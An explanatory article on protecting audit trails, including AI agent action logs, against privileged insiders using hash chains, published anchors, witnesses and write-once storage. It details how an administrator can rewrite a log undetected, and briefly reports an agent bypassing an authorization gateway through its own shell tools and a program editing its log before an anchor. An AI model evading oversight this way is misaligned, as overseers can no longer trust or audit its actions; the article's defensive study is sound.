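# Write-once storage and published hashes as protection for audit trails against insiders

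## Why a database table is weak evidence against its own administrator

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions, kept so that someone can later establish who did what. Banks keep audit trails of payments, hospitals record who opened a patient's file, and companies that run AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or running a command) record what those agents did. Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg, in *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs*, list fields where US federal regulations require such logs, including drug approval, medical disclosure and electronic voting. They add that storing every interaction in a separate audit log does not by itself allow an organisation to vouch for its data, because the log then needs a guarantee too.

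The gap is widest when the suspect is a privileged insider, meaning a person or program with legitimate rights to change the system that holds the log. One of the two main technical defences against such insiders is write-once storage, which accepts new data but prevents anyone from changing or deleting it. The other is to give a short fingerprint of the log, at regular intervals, to someone outside the operator's control. Both make up for a weakness in the most common form of audit trail, a database table.

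Take a small table of this kind, in which each row records one action of an AI agent that handles a company's invoices.

| Row | Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0900 | read file | March invoices | 212 lines |
| 2 | 0902 | send payment | 9500 euros to account 4471 | accepted |
| 3 | 0905 | send email | receipt to supplier | sent |
| 4 | 0907 | delete file | March invoices | deleted |

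The harness, not the language model, writes these rows. It is the software that runs the agent, calls tools on the model's behalf and usually writes the log. Suppose the invoice was for 950 euros, the agent paid ten times too much, and the database administrator, who also configured the agent, wants to hide the error.

### What an administrator can do to the table

The quickest way to tamper with the table is an ordinary command that changes 9500 to 950 or deletes row 2. Permissions are meant to prevent this, but they do not stop everyone. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a "superuser" bypasses every permission check except the right to log in, according to the manual page *Role Attributes*. A table's owner has nearly as much freedom over that table. Owners can revoke their own right to change it, making it read-only for themselves as well as for everyone else, but they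 can always grant the right back, according to Postgres Pro's *Privileges*.

Many designers protect an audit table with a trigger, a small program that the database runs automatically whenever someone changes the table. The trigger can raise an error at every attempt to update or delete a row, which makes the table append-only for most users, but an administrator can disable it. Crunchy Data's *ALTER TABLE*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual page on changing a table's definition, states that a disabled trigger remains in the database but does not run. An administrator can therefore disable the trigger, edit the row and enable the trigger again with three commands, and afterwards the table looks as well protected as before. The administrator can also use a setting that marks a session as a replica, a secondary copy of the database, because triggers in their default state do not fire in such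 a session. The table's owner can prevent this by setting the trigger to fire always, but can reverse that setting just as easily.

Databases can also log administrative commands, including the one that disables a trigger. This offers limited protection, because the administrator normally controls the second log's configuration and the disk that stores it, and so can tamper with that log too.

The ledger feature of Microsoft's SQL Server includes append-only tables that block updates and deletions at the level of the programming interface, even for administrators. But according to Microsoft's *Ledger overview*, anyone who controls the machine can bypass these checks by editing the database files in storage.

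An administrator can also restore last night's backup, which removes every row written since, and then re-enter the harmless ones. The time column usually comes from the host machine's clock, so an administrator can set the clock back, insert a row that seems to date from last week, and then set the clock forward again.

In each of these cases, the permission or trigger is a setting in the system that the administrator runs, and it binds only people who cannot change it. Adding another rule to guard the first one helps only if somebody else controls the second rule.

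### Hashes, hash chains and Merkle trees

A common proposal is to add cryptography to the table. The basic tool is the hash, a short fixed-length value computed from data in such a way that finding different data with the same value is infeasible. Most of the systems discussed here use SHA-256, which turns any input, from one word to a whole disk, into 256 bits. Changing a single character of the input produces a value with no visible relation to the old one.

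A hash chain is a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes one for AI agents. The system is a gateway that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls, and it appends a row to its audit log for each decision. Every row holds a sequence number, the previous row's hash and a hash of its own,

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1},\ i,\ r_i)$$

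where $r_i$ stands for the contents of row $i$ in a fixed encoding. To verify the log, a program starts from a fixed initial value, recomputes every hash in order and reports the first break. It distinguishes a gap in the sequence numbers from a wrong predecessor, and both from a row whose contents no longer match its hash.

In a Merkle tree, the program hashes each row, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The root depends on every row, and a short proof can show that a given row belongs to the tree. Microsoft's ledger combines Merkle trees with a hash chain. One tree covers the rows that a transaction changed, another covers the transactions in a block, and each block's hash covers the previous block's hash.

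### Rewriting a four-row chain

Real SHA-256 values are too long to follow by eye, so the example uses a toy hash that readers can check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the row's time and every number in the row's arguments and result, and keeps the last three digits. The first row uses 0 as the previous hash.

Row 1 gives 900 + 212 = 1112, so its hash is 112. Row 2 gives 7 × 112 + 902 + 9500 + 4471 = 15,657, so its hash is 657. Row 3 gives 7 × 657 + 905 = 5504, so its hash is 504. Row 4 gives 7 × 504 + 907 = 4435, so its hash is 435.

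The administrator now changes 9500 to 950 in row 2 and leaves everything else alone. A checking program recomputes row 2 and gets 7 × 112 + 902 + 950 + 4471 = 7107, hence 107. The table still contains 657, so verification fails.

If the administrator overwrites 657 with 107, row 2 checks out but row 3 does not, because the table holds 504 and the hash computed with the new predecessor is 654. The administrator writes 654 into row 3, which breaks row 4, and then writes 485 into row 4, which is the last row, so no other hash needs to change.

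| Row | Hash in the original table | Hash after the full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | 657 | 107 |
| 3 | 504 | 654 |
| 4 | 435 | 485 |

Verification now passes on every row, because the new chain is exactly the one the harness would have produced if the agent had paid 950 euros. Only the last value differs, 485 instead of 435, and only somebody who recorded 435 where the administrator cannot reach it can detect the change (which is the idea behind publishing hashes).

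The toy hash is weak. A payment of 8500 euros would also have given 657, so an insider could have substituted it without changing any later row. SHA-256 prevents this substitution. But the administrator in the example did not use it, so a stronger hash function does not protect against the full rewrite.

The size of a realistic log does not stop an administrator from altering a row and recomputing the hash chain. Ten million rows of 500 bytes each make 5 gigabytes. At an assumed hashing speed of 500 megabytes a second, recomputing the entire chain takes about ten seconds, or about half that if the altered row is in the middle. Writing ten million new hashes back into the table will take longer than computing them, but the whole job is still small. A deliberately slow hash function would help little, because an honest auditor has to recompute the same chain and would be slowed just as much.

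With a Merkle tree, the administrator has even less to do. A tree over ten million rows is 24 levels high, so after changing one row the administrator only has to recompute that row's hash and the 24 hashes above it, up to and including the root.

An administrator can remove the end of the log without recomputing anything. If rows 3 and 4 are deleted from the original table, rows 1 and 2 still form a valid chain that ends in 657. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences, notes of its own audit log that every initial stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log looks just like a log that was always shorter. Restoring an old backup has the same effect. In the released version, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. The paper therefore concludes that the chain detects accidental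 corruption and tampering by people without privileges, but not a privileged rewrite.

An untouched log always passes verification, but so does one that a competent administrator has rewritten, so $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{untouched})$ and $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{rewritten})$ both equal 1. A successful check therefore does not change the odds of tampering, and an auditor who put the chance at one in a hundred beforehand should still put it there afterwards. If the log could only have been altered by a user who can edit a row but cannot correct the later hashes, the second probability is close to 0, and a successful check is excellent evidence that the log is untouched.

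Real administrators are less careful than the one in the example. They forget a replica, a colleague's export from last month, or the modification dates of the files, and investigators do well to look for such traces. But when the evidence comes from a replica or an export, it comes from a copy that the administrator failed to reach rather than from the table itself.

### A secret key on the same host

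The administrator succeeded because anyone can compute the hash function. An obvious response is to require a secret key. A keyed hash mixes the key into the computation, so nobody can produce the right value without it. A digital signature uses a private key to produce the signature and a public key to check it. Outsiders with the public key can check signatures but not forge them, whereas anyone who can check a keyed hash can also forge one. Kodathala acknowledges this limitation in the keyed tags that *aiAuthZ* puts on user messages, which do not prove authorship to a third party as a signature would.

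Neither technique helps if the key is stored on the machine that the insider runs. The harness uses the key every time it writes a row, so the key has to be within its reach, typically in a configuration file or in memory, where an administrator of that machine can read it. If the harness in the toy example multiplied by a secret number instead of by 7, an administrator who had read that number could repeat the calculation and get a clean chain again. Special hardware that signs without revealing the key makes the key harder to copy, but an insider who can send requests to the hardware could have it sign the altered rows.

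*Event auditing system*, a patent on protecting logs kept on machines that an attacker might take over, says that the security of most systems ultimately depends on protecting their keys, which is a particular problem on an untrusted machine. The patent's first way to avoid this problem is for the untrusted machine to send each log entry to a trusted machine as it arises, which requires a reliable, fast channel that is always open.

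A key helps when the people who control the table don't have it. *BioFirewall* offers an optional keyed chain, which extends detection to an attacker who can write to the log's storage but lacks the key. A database administrator with no access to the harness's machine is in that position, and many companies could restrict access this way.

Another refinement is to change the key with every row. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which John Kelsey outlines a scheme he worked on with Bruce Schneier. The logging machine authenticates each record with the current key, then derives the next key through a one-way function, which nobody can feasibly run backwards. If the machine also erases each old key, an intruder who arrives at row 3 cannot alter row 2 and authenticate it again. Kelsey cautions that the logging machine has to be honest when it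 writes the logs. That is a reasonable assumption about a server before a break-in, but a poor one about an administrator who installed the server and may have kept the first key, from which all the others can be derived.

### What the table is still good for

The table is still useful, because most of the people and programs that might damage a log are not its administrators. Database permissions prevent an employee with read-only access, or an agent whose account can only insert rows, from changing existing rows. A hash chain also catches disk errors and careless repairs.

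A database also protects against accidental loss. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that records silently disappeared when several processes wrote to an audit ledger at the same time, with no attack involved. The loss was 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. The tests also found 12 torn lines and showed that readers skip malformed lines without notice unless something counts them separately. Databases that treat each insertion as a transaction exist in large part to prevent such accidents, so a company that moves its agent logs from a shared text file into a database table gains protection against them, but none against the database's administrator.

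Organisational measures offer more protection. One is separation of duties, the rule that no one person should have the power both to commit an act and to conceal it. Here, whoever configures the invoice agent would not administer the log, so hiding the overpayment would take two people, or one person with two accounts. Copying each row immediately to another team's server works similarly. The administrator can still change the first copy, but it will no longer match the second.

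The same rule can apply to the agent, which is also a privileged insider if it can write to the database that holds its log. Kodathala places the gateway, its policy and its audit log on infrastructure for which the agent holds no credentials. This is meant to prevent the agent from altering the log, but the gateway's administrator still could. Kodathala acknowledges that a full compromise of the gateway's host defeats the design, and that a privileged rewrite of the whole audit table can be detected only by comparing the table with a chain value stored elsewhere.

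A second team's server may be enough for a company that worries about one dishonest employee. A regulator or a customer in a lawsuit worries that the company as a whole would like row 2 to read 950, and both teams work for the company. Often they also share a superior, or a cloud account whose owner can reset either team's passwords. When the two copies disagree, an outsider learns that somebody changed one of them but not which one, unless there is a separate reason to trust the second team. Separation therefore makes tampering harder, sometimes much harder, but the outsider still has to trust the company's claim that the teams were really separate.

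### Unchanged, true and complete

Permissions and triggers are meant to prevent changes, as are retention locks, which make ordinary storage refuse changes until a set date. Hash chains can only help detect changes. Microsoft says its ledger cannot stop someone from editing the database files, but that verification will reveal the edit. This holds only if somebody runs the verification and the attacker cannot reach the values it compares against. Microsoft describes how an attacker who can reach those values could change the data, generate hashes that fit the changed data, and replace the stored values with the new ones.

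A log is tamper-evident if someone can detect changes to it, even if nothing prevents them. A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries. If the harness recorded 950 at 09:02 but sent 9500, the chain, the signatures and the second team's copy will all preserve the wrong number.

The log can also be incomplete, meaning that some relevant action never got a row, even if nobody changed the rows that exist. Had the harness never recorded the payment, the table would hold three rows in a valid chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of whatever the audited party chose to submit cannot establish that the agent behaved. Compare a world in which the agent did something forbidden and the log left it out with a world in which the agent did no such thing. The signed entries and any outside copies of their hashes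 are the same in both, so an auditor cannot tell from them which world is the actual one.

Logs can sometimes establish that an agent misbehaved. The same paper notes that one authenticated action can be enough to contradict a claim of good conduct, if there is also a complete record of what the agent was allowed to do. A company's own log is therefore weaker evidence when the company uses it to defend itself.

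Designers of agent logs mostly know this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents that use tools and lists completeness as a non-goal. The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not ensure that all events do. Ensuring that would take something like a gateway that no action can bypass, and in practice agents find ways around it. When Kodathala tested the gateway with two agent runtimes and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action. It bypassed the gateway entirely, so the gateway's log could not contain a decision about the action.

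## What chaining records and publishing the latest hash can prove

The administrator who changed 9500 to 950 in the invoice log went undetected because nobody outside the company had kept 435, the original hash of the last row. This hash, called the head hash, depends on every earlier entry. A copy of it kept where the log's operator cannot change it is an external anchor. The theory of anchors began with the problem of proving when somebody wrote a document.

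### A timestamping service that might cheat

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, and a notary may stamp them, so an inventor cannot easily add a backdated entry without leaving signs of tampering. A digital file shows no such signs. The simplest substitute is a service that receives a copy of each document and records the date, but the service can then read the document, has to store it, and may lose it. Sending only a hash, which the service signs together with the date, avoids these problems. The service could still collude with a client and sign a hash with an earlier date.

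Haber and Stornetta's solution is to link the certificates. In response to the $n$th request, the service signs

$$C_n = (n,\ t_n,\ id_n,\ y_n;\ L_n), \qquad L_n = (t_{n-1},\ id_{n-1},\ y_{n-1},\ H(L_{n-1}))$$

where $t_n$ is the time, $id_n$ identifies the client, $y_n$ is the hash of the client's document, and $L_n$ carries over the main contents of the certificate before it. Once the next request arrives, the service also tells client $n$ who made it. Anyone who doubts certificate $n$ can then ask client $n+1$ for her certificate, which must contain $y_n$, and can continue along the chain in either direction for as long as they like.

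To back-date a document, the service would have to insert its hash into certificates that other clients already hold. To post-date one, it would need the hashes of requests that have not yet arrived. The only remaining fraud is to fabricate a chain of false certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Haber and Stornetta point out that these constraints on time do not depend on digital signatures. For the constraints to hold, some of the other clients must still be real and keep their certificates.

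When a company chains its own log, the chain contains no other clients' records, so the company can fabricate the whole chain, as the administrator did with four rows.

### Merkle trees and a notice in the Sunday paper

Following a chain link by link is slow, because if one certificate in every $N$ is trustworthy, a challenger may need $N$ steps to reach it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replace the chain with a Merkle tree whose root the participants publicise. For $N$ documents, each participant keeps their own document and about $\log_2 N$ other hashes (20 for a million documents), and can recompute the root from them. They suggest printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement, because libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm. They also describe how a company can chain its own accounting records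 and send the final value for each period to an outside service, as most anchored logs now do.

Haber and Stornetta turned this into a business, Surety, which they spun out of their employer, Bellcore. In the interview *Genesis of Blockchain*, Haber says Surety's first commercial notice was a classified advertisement in the Sunday *New York Times* in 1995, and that a trial notice ran in 1991. Each week, Surety built a Merkle tree over that week's hashes and printed the root, according to BSV Blockchain's *The little-known history of blockchain, as told by its inventors*. One of the two inventors says in NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future* that every bit of the printed number depends on every request since 1995.

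Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* claims that a customer can check a record without Surety's involvement, using only the seal and the printed value. The page is marketing, but this claim follows from the construction, since anyone can recompute the path to the root. A seal proves only that a record has not changed since it was sealed, so the page goes too far in claiming that a seal proves a record unaltered since its creation.

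The newspaper notice also dates a record less precisely than the seal does. A seal made on Monday carries Monday's time, but the notice shows only that the record existed by the following Sunday. To confirm the earlier time, a verifier relies on Surety or its other customers. Letters Blogatory, a lawyer's blog, similarly objects that a newspaper advertisement cannot show that the computer's clock was right.

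### Why an anchored entry cannot change

For an audit trail with entries $e_1, e_2, \dots$, an ordinary hash chain is enough:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ e_i)$$

with a fixed starting value $h_0$. Suppose an outsider holds the anchor $(n, h_n)$, and the operator later produces a different log of $n$ entries, $e'_1, \dots, e'_n$, that ends in the same head hash.

Let $j$ be the last position at which the inputs $(h_{j-1}, e_j)$ and $(h'_{j-1}, e'_j)$ differ. Such a position exists because the logs differ. The outputs $h_j$ and $h'_j$ are equal, however. If $j = n$, this is because both logs match the anchor. If $j < n$, it is because the outputs are part of the inputs at $j+1$, which are the same in both logs. The operator has therefore found a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash.

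Anyone who changes an anchored entry must therefore find a collision, change the anchor as well, or leave a mismatch that a check will reveal. This is true whatever permissions the operator has, so the protection works even against an administrator. Finding a SHA-256 collision by brute force takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, or about 11 billion years at $10^{21}$ hashes a second.

The anchor should include the number of entries. If the anchor records four entries and the table has only two rows, anyone can see the mismatch without recomputing hashes.

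The hash function has to resist an attacker who chooses both inputs, since an operator could prepare two versions of an entry with the same hash before writing either into the log. Haber and Stornetta note that signers have an interest in following the rules of a signature scheme, whereas a dishonest client of a timestamping service might welcome a hash function whose collisions are easy to find.

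Timestamps also become doubtful if somebody later breaks the hash function used to issue them. MD4, which Haber and Stornetta cited as a practical choice, has since been broken. They proposed renewing old certificates with a newer function before the old one fails. Bayer and colleagues corrected the method a year later. The new timestamp has to cover both the document and its certificate, because timestamping the certificate alone doesn't help once collisions in the old function are easy to find. A company that keeps agent logs for ten years should therefore be ready to anchor the logs again, along with their old anchors.

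### Hourly anchors and the exposure window

Suppose the company now sends the head hash to an outsider every hour, and at 10:03 the invoice agent again pays 9500 euros instead of 950. Whether the administrator can rewrite the row without being detected depends on when they do it.

| Time | Rewritten at 10:40 | Rewritten at 11:05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Anchor covers all earlier rows | Anchor covers all earlier rows |
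| 10:03 | Harness records 9500 | Harness records 9500 |
| 10:40 | Administrator writes 950 and recomputes the chain | No change |
| 11:00 | Anchor fixes 950 | Anchor fixes 9500 |
| 11:05 | No change | Administrator writes 950 and recomputes the chain |
| Later check | Passes | Fails |

The rewrite at 10:40 escapes detection, and the 11:00 anchor then serves as evidence for the false row. An employee who remembers seeing 9500 has to dispute a record that passes every test.

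The exposure window is the time between an event and the moment its record is anchored or locked, during which an insider can change the record unnoticed. If anchors follow at intervals of $T$, and each takes a time $d$ to get beyond the operator's reach, an event at time $t$ after some anchor has the window

$$w(t) = \lceil t/T \rceil\, T - t + d$$

With $T = 60$ minutes, $t = 3$ minutes and a negligible $d$, the window is 57 minutes. The average window for events spread evenly over the hour is $T/2 + d$, and no window exceeds $T + d$ as long as the anchors arrive. If the 11:00 anchor fails and the 12:00 one succeeds, the payment at 10:03 has a window of 117 minutes.

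The delay $d$ is easy to underestimate. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a position paper on anchoring agent records to blockchains, Brömme (2026) counts a record as anchored only once the anchoring system has verifiably included it and, if the system has a finality stage, finalized it. An operator can also deliberately lengthen the delay by withholding anchors. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists this as a limitation because only an outsider watching for regular anchors would notice.

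How much harm a window does depends on when the insider acquires a motive to alter the record. Haber and Stornetta call a large class of business documents "tamper-unpredictable" because nobody knows which ones are incriminating, or how they would need to change, until long after they have been timestamped. If the supplier complains about the overpayment in June, an anchor from the same evening in March is early enough.

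A program that is trying to hide its actions has a reason to alter its log from the start. If it can write to that log, it needs perhaps a second to replace a row, and publishing the latest hash every hour leaves it up to an hour to do so. Publishing every minute would still leave it ample time.

Haber and Stornetta suggest a stricter arrangement that makes timestamping part of the event itself. In their example, a telephone switch cannot process the next call until it has the linking information from the last one. An agent's harness could similarly record the intended payment, send the head hash to an outsider and make the payment only after getting a receipt. Any later rewrite of the intended payment would then conflict with the hash sent to the outsider, but every action would be delayed until its receipt arrived.

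### What an anchor leaves open

If the check succeeds, an anchor proves that the entries in the copy being examined existed in exactly this form by the time of the anchor. On its own, it shows only the latest time they could have been written, so a row marked 10:03 may have been written at 10:59 if the anchor came later.

Bayer and colleagues point out that a document can be shown to have been created after a given moment only if it reports an event that nobody could have predicted before then. If the receipt for the 10:00 anchor contains a value that was unpredictable before 10:00, the harness can enter the receipt as the first row of the new hour. Every later row depends on that row, so the harness must have hashed all of them after 10:00. It therefore hashed the payment row between 10:00 and 11:00, although the payment itself may have happened earlier.

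An anchor does not make a log more accurate or complete. Brömme notes that a compromised logging pipeline could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. An anchor also does not protect rows written after it, and at one row a second and one anchor an hour, up to 3600 rows can be unprotected. If the company destroys the log, the anchor shows that a log of a certain length existed, but nobody can reconstruct the contents from a 32-byte hash.

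A timestamp also doesn't show that the log was the only one. In the four-row example, the administrator could have had both 435 and 485 timestamped on the same morning, then waited to see which version was more convenient. Both certificates would be genuine. To rule this out, the parties have to agree in advance where the log's anchors will appear and how many there will be. *Agent Flight Recorder* has each operator publish the address and identity it will anchor from. If two anchors from that identity cover the same period, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

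### Keys that the machine erases

Changing the key with every row, as in the scheme that Kelsey outlined, protects some of the rows not yet covered by a published hash against an intruder who arrives partway through. The goal is forward integrity, which means that entries written before a break-in stay protected even after the intruder has obtained the current key. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining this goal for audit logs, in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey published their scheme in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* in 1998, and a journal version in 1999.

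The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a first key, $A_0$. For entry $j$, the logging machine computes the chain hash $Y_j$ and adds a tag,

$$Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

where MAC is a keyed hash (the published version also mixes a fixed label into the key update). Because the machine erases each $A_j$ after use, an intruder who breaks in at 10:40 cannot produce a new tag for the row from 10:03. The trusted machine can derive every key from $A_0$ and check every tag.

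Schneier and Kelsey's scheme cannot be used to prove that rows written after a break-in are genuine, and they consider it useful only for machines that cannot send every entry to a trusted machine immediately.

Ma and Tsudik found another gap, the truncation attack, in which an intruder deletes the most recent entries because they are the most likely to record the break-in. The remaining entries still have valid tags, and the trusted machine has no record of how many there should be. The number cannot be calculated from the clock, because most systems log events as they occur and not at a fixed rate.

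An intruder who truncates a log cannot convincingly add new rows, because the next row would need a key that the machine has erased. He can, however, crash the machine to make it look as if an ordinary failure ended the log. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) study attackers who alter a log and then disguise the damage with a crash. They also consider an insider who watches the log as it grows and tries to rewind the system to an earlier state.

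Ma and Tsudik also describe an attack on a shortcut in the checking procedure, in which a semi-trusted verifier reads the log on the machine and sends only the last chain hash and its tag to the trusted machine. An intruder can change rows from before the break-in, recompute the chain hashes, leave the old tags, which no longer match, and use the current key to produce a valid tag for the last row. The log then passes the verifier's check. The trusted machine detects the fraud only after it has received the whole log and checked every tag.

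Their remedy is to fold all the signatures into a single running signature and erase the individual ones. An intruder can add to the running signature or start a new one, but cannot remove an entry from it. However, checking one row requires checking the whole log. Keeping the individual signatures as well would avoid this, but would make truncation possible again unless the scheme has further protection.

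An anchor that includes the row count stops anyone from truncating the part of the log before it. A log that uses both chaining and anchors is therefore protected up to the last anchor, even against its operator. Records added after that anchor have some protection against intruders but none against the operator.

### Short proofs from a history tree

An auditor who receives a head hash every hour needs to check whether the 11:00 log continues the 10:00 log or replaces it. With a hash chain, the auditor has to process every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* presents the history tree, a Merkle tree that grows with the log, to reduce this work. They estimate that proving one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, while their prototype needs 3 kilobytes.

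The operator of a history tree can give two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof, which Crosby and Wallach call a "membership proof", shows that a particular entry is at a particular place in the log. It consists of the hashes the auditor needs to compute the root hash from the entry. A consistency proof, which they call an "incremental proof", shows that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of a later version.

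Suppose the log had three rows at 10:00 and seven at 11:00, and the auditor holds both roots. The operator sends her five hashes: one for rows 1 and 2 together, one for row 3, one for row 4, one for rows 5 and 6 together, and one for row 7. She recomputes the 10:00 root from the first two hashes, treating all later places in the tree as empty, and the 11:00 root from all five. If both results match the roots she holds, she can conclude, without seeing any rows, that the first three are the same in both logs, because a different set of rows with the same 10:00 root would be a hash collision.

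Both kinds of proof grow with the logarithm of the log's length, so doubling the log adds only about one level to the tree. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) introduces the same kind of structure for readers who suspect that the operator wants to omit entries or remove them later, though the proofs address only removal.

Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will audit a particular head hash, since the operator can then alter the entries it covers. In their design, clients pass each new head hash to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. Auditors may skip entries, because the hashes above those entries still fix their contents and a later audit can return to them.

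The paper also addresses companies' frequent obligation to delete old records. Its trees can store attributes of the entries, such as a label for those that must be kept. Operators can then delete entries under an agreed rule and prove that they deleted nothing else.

### Split views, gossip and witnesses

A dishonest operator can keep two logs and show the customer the one that ends in 435, with the payment of 9500 euros, and the regulator the one that ends in 485. This is called a split view, and the proofs described so far do not reveal it. Each log is internally consistent, so the operator can keep giving the customer and the regulator valid inclusion and consistency proofs as long as each of them sees only one version.

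The customer and the regulator can expose the deception by comparing head hashes. Two head hashes for the same number of entries should be identical. If they differ and the operator signed both, they prove misconduct. For different numbers of entries, the operator should be able to supply a consistency proof. Crosby and Wallach propose that clients and auditors exchange head hashes among themselves, a practice cryptographers call gossip, or that the operator publish each one where everyone sees the same value. A newspaper is well suited to this because it would be hard to print one hash in the customer's copy and another in the regulator's.

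Gossip requires readers to be in contact, and the customer and the regulator may not know of each other. A witness, an independent party that stores or signs head hashes without recording the actions themselves, can compare the hashes instead. For each log, the witness keeps the last head hash it signed and signs a new one only if the operator provides a consistency proof from the old one. Readers then reject any head hash without enough witness signatures.

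If readers require signatures from $k$ of $n$ witnesses, any two sets of $k$ signers share at least $2k - n$ witnesses. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting head hashes, so the operator can create a split view only if every shared witness is dishonest. If readers require three signatures out of five, one corrupt witness may be enough. If they require four, the operator must corrupt at least three, but two unavailable witnesses will halt the log.

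Haber and Stornetta's second scheme from 1991 is an early form of witnessing, with a way to stop the client from choosing friendly witnesses. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator, whose output selects $k$ clients who must sign the hash with the current time. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all clients would cooperate in a fraud, a cheat has to try about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ documents before the generator selects only accomplices. With half the clients dishonest and $k = 40$, this takes about a trillion attempts. If nine in ten are dishonest, the same protection requires about 262 signatures.

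The best-known system built on these ideas is Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013 as RFC 6962. Web browsers use certificates to check which cryptographic key belongs to which site. If a company issues a false certificate for a bank, by mistake or under pressure, an impostor can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs built as Merkle trees, where domain owners can look for certificates they never requested. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed period, which corresponds to the exposure window. Cryptographers have proved that an operator who shows different trees to different readers will be exposed once the readers compare them, provided that nobody can find collisions or forge signatures. The specification largely leaves open how readers should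 make that comparison.

The Certificate Transparency model only partly fits agent logs. Certificates are public, and every domain owner has a reason to look for false ones. An agent's actions are mostly confidential, so outsiders can hold only hashes, and few people besides the operator would notice a wrong or missing row. Witnesses are easier to carry over because they never need to see the rows. As of September 2026, *Agent Flight Recorder* still listed a common standard for agent logs modelled on Certificate Transparency as future work.

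Schneier and Kelsey describe a cheaper method, similar to witnessing, for organisations with many machines. The machines record one another's current chain hashes in their own logs, so an intruder who rewrites one log must also rewrite entries on machines they may not control. If all the machines belong to one company, this protects against an intruder or one dishonest employee, but not against the company itself.

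### Whom each anchor asks the verifier to trust

All external anchors preserve the same few bytes, and they differ in who could falsify them.

| Anchor | What the verifier relies on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed head hash held by the other party | That party kept it, and the operator's signing key was secure | The other party loses it, or the operator disputes the signature |
| Newspaper notice | Printed copies survive in many places | Notices appear too rarely for the dispute |
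| Timestamp authority | The authority is honest and its key is secure | It signs a false time, or somebody steals the key |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or readers and witnesses who compare head hashes | A split view |
| Public blockchain | The chain stays available and does not reverse old entries | Anchors arrive late, or the chain dies out |

A timestamp authority under the internet standard RFC 3161 signs a hash together with the time. Haber and Stornetta considered a similar design before they introduced links, but went further because the verifier has to trust the authority. For many disputes that is acceptable, because an authority with thousands of customers has little to gain from helping one of them cheat. An operator can also get timestamps from several authorities, so that a fraud would require all of them to collude.

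*Agent Flight Recorder* compares five options, from no anchor to a public blockchain, and concludes that only the blockchain works without prior agreement on whose infrastructure to trust. With a blockchain, anyone who has the disclosed record and its proof can check the record, even if the operator has gone out of business. If two companies whose agents delegated work to each other have a dispute, neither has to accept the other's choice of authority.

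The comparison leaves out newspaper notices, which also let anyone check the hash and also outlive the operator. To verify a blockchain anchor, a person must still know which address belongs to the operator's log, and *Agent Flight Recorder* has the operator announce this separately. Unless the other party received the announcement before the dispute, the operator could keep two logs at two addresses. The verifier also needs the records themselves, which the blockchain does not store. Many of the cheaper networks that run on top of a main blockchain depend on a single company to order their transactions. If that company fails, anchors may be delayed until the operator submits them directly to the main chain. The paper's tests included none of the alternatives, so its case for blockchains rests on an argument about trust rather than a measured advantage.

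*Agent Flight Recorder* considers a hash chain on write-once storage, a cheaper solution, sufficient for a company's internal audit. If two parties have already agreed on an auditor, it says that a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler. Brömme builds his design around a blockchain but says that the same evidence model would work with a transparency log or a timestamp authority, provided that the designers state whom each one requires the verifier to trust. He excludes a log that the operator runs within its own domain, because it may be tamper-evident but still requires trust in the operator.

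In a dispute between two parties, it may be enough for one to have sent the other its signed head hashes. If the invoice company signs its head hash every hour and sends it to the supplier, the supplier holds the company's signature on a hash that covers the 435 entry. If the company later produces a log with the same number of rows but ending in 485, its head hash won't match the signed one, and the supplier can show this without a newspaper, timestamp authority or blockchain. A regulator who arrives two years later is in a weaker position, because the supplier may have deleted the message or settled with the company. A head hash is only 32 bytes, so the company could also send it to a timestamp authority and a public log, and the regulator would then need only one of the three to have kept an honest copy.

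## What write-once storage enforces, and its known weaknesses

Nobody can recover a deleted log from its published hash, so companies use write-once storage to preserve the log itself. Manufacturers implement this storage in several ways, and how well it protects against an insider depends on what blocks changes and who controls that mechanism.

### Discs, tapes and locked disks

A recordable optical disc itself prevents changes, because the drive makes permanent marks on it that no password or setting can undo. *Content Immutable Storage*, an IBM research report (Hsu, Huang and Ong, 2004), calls this the traditional way to keep electronic records trustworthy. It also describes the method as too slow and expensive for large archives, because a company has to manage an ever-growing number of discs.

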